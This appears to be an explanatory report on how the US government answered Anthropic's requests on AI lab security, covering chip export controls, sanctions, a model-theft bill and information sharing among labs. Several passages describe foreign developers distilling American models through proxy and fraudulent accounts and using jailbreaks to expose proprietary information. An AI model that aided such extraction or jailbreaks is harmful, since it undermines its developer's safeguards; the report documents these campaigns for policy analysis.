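Anthropic's requests focused mainly on chips. Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor the US could control. He asked them to keep chips like Nvidia's H200 out of China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. In its March submission, Anthropic had already asked for controls on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, more money for export enforcement, and limits on exporting certain model weights.

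### The AI Action Plan

The government gave its first broad answer in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with two other government offices. Industries such as health care already have similar centres, where competing organisations share warnings about hackers, and Anthropic had cited these as its model.

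The centre was still in development in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same audience the government wanted to "get that relationship right".

The White House also planned high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. This only partly met Anthropic's request, which was for standards for the clusters where companies train their models.

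Anthropic welcomed the plan and wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March submission. The overlaps it described were mostly on energy, government use of AI and safety testing, and it mentioned security coordination only in passing. It wanted the plan to do more to make developers publish their safety testing. It objected more strongly to the administration's recent reversal in allowing exports of the H20 to China. The H20 was slower than some Huawei chips at raw calculation, but no Chinese chip matched its memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can generate text. Reinforcement learning requires a great deal of generated text, so Anthropic thought the H20 was more useful to Chinese developers than its modest speed suggested.

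The administration went further in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That same month, Chhabra urged senators to oppose such sales. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba was distilling Claude on a large scale at that time. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

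### The April 2026 memo

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that the government had information that foreign entities, principally based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Axios reports that he accused them of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He said this let them release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost but lacked the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

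The administration added the worry about ideology to Anthropic's warnings about hacking and biological weapons. Kratsios also predicted that, as American defences improved, developers who relied on distillation would find their models' abilities built on "fragile foundations". If he is right, the campaigns are a smaller long-term threat than the rest of his memo implies.

Kratsios committed the administration to four measures, which Just Security quotes. Officials would tell American AI companies about distillation attempts, including the tactics and actors involved, and make it easier for the companies to coordinate against the campaigns. They would also work with industry on best practices for detecting and defending against distillation, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last measure could lead to penalties for a Chinese developer, and it did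 not commit the government to any particular step.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called the memo "an important move" and said the issue needed more attention. The Washington Examiner quoted her in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which described the campaigns as espionage and said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks. But the passages it quotes from Kratsios are about distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. Readers of such coverage could easily mistake the government's accusation for confirmation of what Amodei said about spies.

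When the memo came out, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the War Department, which had scrapped a $200 million deal with the company. President Trump did say that week that Anthropic was "shaping up", but the dispute makes it less likely that Kratsios was simply doing the company a favour. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about distillation, and sent Beijing a formal message.

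### The model-theft bill

Congress was already working on a law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American closed models, and who had supplied them with networks of fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", report to Congress, and update the report every year for three years. They would also set up a confidential channel for labs to voluntarily give the government information. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China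 get around the chip controls by distilling American models.

Its most useful provision for settling the dispute may be the one requiring officials to assess how the campaigns worked and how much they harmed the US. Just Security expects the findings to include how much distillation contributes to each developer's models, for which the best public estimates are guesses. If the findings were classified, outsiders would still have to rely on officials' judgement, but Congress could question those officials every year, which it can't easily do with Anthropic's security team.

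CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a milder proposal from October 2026. The bill would have NIST develop guidance against distillation and would bring industry together on cyber defence. One of its sponsors told CyberScoop that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

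### The Entity List and the threat of sanctions

The model-theft bill would direct a committee of officials to decide, by majority vote, whether to put each distiller and certain companies it owns on the Entity List. The list is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that anyone selling a listed company goods covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. Under a stricter version, known as Footnote 4, the rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. This matters for AI chips because Nvidia designs its chips in the US but a Taiwanese company makes most of them.

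Listing a company restricts what it can buy, so it is less effective against fraudulent accounts. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Anthropic says Zhipu collected reasoning traces from Claude in June and July 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that August. The listing didn't stop the alleged distillation, though it may well have slowed Zhipu down, and Zhipu might have had more chips without it.

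The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze a distiller's property in the US and forbid transactions with it. These blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licences, so they would hurt a company with foreign customers much more than a listing would.

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, and American and Chinese officials held talks in Chengdu. Chinese state media responded in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI formally accused six Chinese developers of distillation. But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

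Just Security argues that optional sanctions are better than automatic ones because the president can bargain with them, for example by holding off if a developer gives up its fraudulent accounts. This bargaining works only while Chinese companies believe he might impose the sanctions. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba sent Claude more than a hundred million requests after Kratsios's memo, which suggests that a general warning did not deter it.

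### The chip rules of November 2026

Chip policy changed quickly in the autumn, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer and was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal led both parties to push for tighter chip controls.

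On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of remote computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers any customer that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, so it applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, as Anthropic's own ban does.

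Chhabra had asked the government to close two loopholes, remote access to computing power and remote access to frontier models. The rule addresses the first but not the second. It also rescinds an earlier Biden administration rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, although Anthropic had asked the White House to restrict exports of certain weights. An export control wouldn't stop a thief, but it could stop a company from storing its weights in a country where they would be easier to steal.

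The rule took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and that officials will decide case by case. Generous licensing could therefore undo much of the rule's effect.

Chinese developers still expected trouble. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, and one source said the rule could delay it until 2027. The unnamed sources at these companies may be exaggerating, since they would like Washington to relent. But their worry about losing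 data centres abroad suggests that they can't get by on distillation alone.

Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the labs' defences against distillation would probably affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on remote computing, because they disrupt the later training behind intermediate releases. He thought limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects the effect of such limits to vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

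### After the Shenzhen summit

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and met Xi Jinping the next day, as the chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, by China's account, the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough. Beijing's summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an agreement on distillation.

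The US government continued to tighten its rules. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List over the diversion of chips to China, not distillation. It did not apply Footnote 4 to them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, argued that the listing would therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

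Congress then moved to put tighter limits into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access to them.
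- The Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chip-making tools, and would have the US impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a way of tracking their location or of monitoring stocks.

These bills would give Anthropic much of what Chhabra asked for, though the administration could still allow sales of the H200. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law. The model-theft bill was also a candidate for inclusion in the defence act, but Eastland's account of the agreement covers only the three chip bills.

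### What became of each request

The table compares Anthropic's nine requests on lab security and access with what the government had done by early December 2026. Agencies can speed up clearances or expand intelligence work without announcing it, so requests marked "unclear" may have been acted on.

| Request | What the government had done | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-sharing channels | Partly met. Officials were still discussing the AI-ISAC in February; the April memo promised to share intelligence about distillers | Nextgov; Just Security |
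| Monitoring with Five Eyes partners | Partly met. American and British government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, but any joint work by intelligence agencies is unclear | CAISI |
| Top intelligence priority for adversaries' AI | Unclear. The NSA co-wrote the September advisory, but may have relied partly on the labs' findings | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Faster security clearances | Unclear. The April memo's four measures do not include them | Just Security |
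| Security standards for AI clusters | Partly met. The Action Plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use | White House |
| Confidential-computing standards | Unclear. The April memo was about distillation, which encrypted weights do not prevent | Just Security |
| Purchasing incentives | Partly met. The defence act for fiscal 2026 tells the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI it buys | The act itself |
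| Study of highly agentic models | Unclear. The Action Plan supports research on controlling AI systems, which is related | Anthropic |
| Industry-wide limits on access for Chinese companies | Not met by the November rule, which restricts computing power and not models | Holland & Knight |

Even where the government did what Anthropic wanted, the company may not deserve much credit. Members of both parties had supported chip controls for years, and the Nvidia scandal explains the timing of the November rule better than anything Anthropic did. Anthropic's influence is easier to see on distillation, because the State Department's warning in April named the same three developers that Anthropic had named in February, though OpenAI had also made accusations.

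### Should rival labs share what they know?

Suppose a distiller uses models from three labs, and each lab independently has a 50% chance of recognising it. If the labs share what they find, the chance that at least one recognises it and can warn the others is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%.

Antitrust law makes the labs cautious about sharing information on distillation, which is why Anthropic raised the issue in its June letter to senators. Just Security's article cites an April Bloomberg report that the labs had shared little because they were unsure what the law allowed. The article's author thinks narrow exchanges of security information would probably be legal, but that company lawyers will hold back without clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a similar protection the next year. The author's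 organisation has asked the agencies for guidance on distillation too.

The government has not consistently offered this kind of protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new federal council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure. The council's charter drops the liability protection that companies valued most in its predecessor.

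There is a good argument for keeping any exemption narrow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell many of the leading American models, and letting them discuss suspicious customers could lead them to agree on whom to serve. Sharing flags would also spread mistakes. If each lab wrongly flagged one honest customer in a thousand, and all three acted on one another's flags, about three in a thousand honest customers would lose access to all three labs. An exemption could let labs share technical signs such as IP addresses and payment details, forbid them to discuss prices or products, and leave each lab to decide for itself about every account.

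### Closer ties with intelligence agencies

The case for more help from the agencies is that a company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone. Defense One reports that recent executive orders on quantum computing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to do more to protect that research. The White House has also directed national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework. Former officials described AI labs to Congress as top targets, so it would be odd to protect them less carefully than quantum research.

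Some of the burden falls on people who had no say. Anthropic wanted the channels to carry reports of malicious use of its models as well as warnings about hackers, so some of the information would come from what customers type. It already holds the Chinese police and military data that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded. A foreign company might reasonably wonder whether its own requests could reach an American agency. Closer cooperation may also bring more scrutiny of the labs' Chinese-born staff.

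A lab that depends on the government for warnings and clearances may find it harder to refuse the government's other requests. The War Department dispute shows that Anthropic and the government sometimes disagree. Clear limits on what labs may share, and public reports on how much they share, would reduce these risks while still letting the government help labs defend against state hackers.

### Sanctions and open models

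Critics of sanctions worry about the effect on American companies that use Chinese models. Just Security's article, which supports sanctions, accepts that blocking a developer would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models. Cloud companies would have to check their customers for links to sanctioned developers. The article suggests exemptions and time to wind down existing business, which would soften the effect on American companies but also on the developers.

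Kratsios wrote that there is "nothing open" about models derived from "malicious exploitation". But American researchers can inspect and modify a downloaded model regardless of how its developer trained it. US officials seem to prefer narrower measures. Zhou describes bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and The Standard reports that officials are considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of them. Disclosure would burden companies less than a ban and let customers decide, though it could also steer them towards Anthropic for reasons unrelated to security.

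A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip export controls help the rivals they are meant to hold back. In 1998 he voted for strict rules on exporting American satellites, and foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

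Anthropic answers that China will pursue self-reliance whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling them only fills the gap until China can make its own. Chhabra said in 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that the US probably made about a hundred times as many. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, so Huawei's growth does not show that export controls created the competition. But the controls probably gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to accept inferior domestic chips, and each year of orders helps Huawei improve them. The two sides mostly disagree about timescale. If the next two years matter most, as Amodei believes, slowing China now is worth losing some of the market later. If the competition lasts for decades, the satellite example is more worrying.

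### Talks with China

The US and China also need to talk about AI, and each new restriction gives Beijing a reason to stop. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. China has strong options. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs to strain relations.

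The talks have continued so far. Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead weeks after Kratsios published his memo, and the September accusation did not prevent that month's agreement. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China has a strong interest in keeping Trump friendly because it fears further controls. If she is right, pressure may get Beijing to negotiate, but only while Washington has something left to threaten or concede. Sanctions on DeepSeek or Alibaba would use up part of that leverage, which may be one reason the administration threatened them in July but had not imposed them by mid-October.
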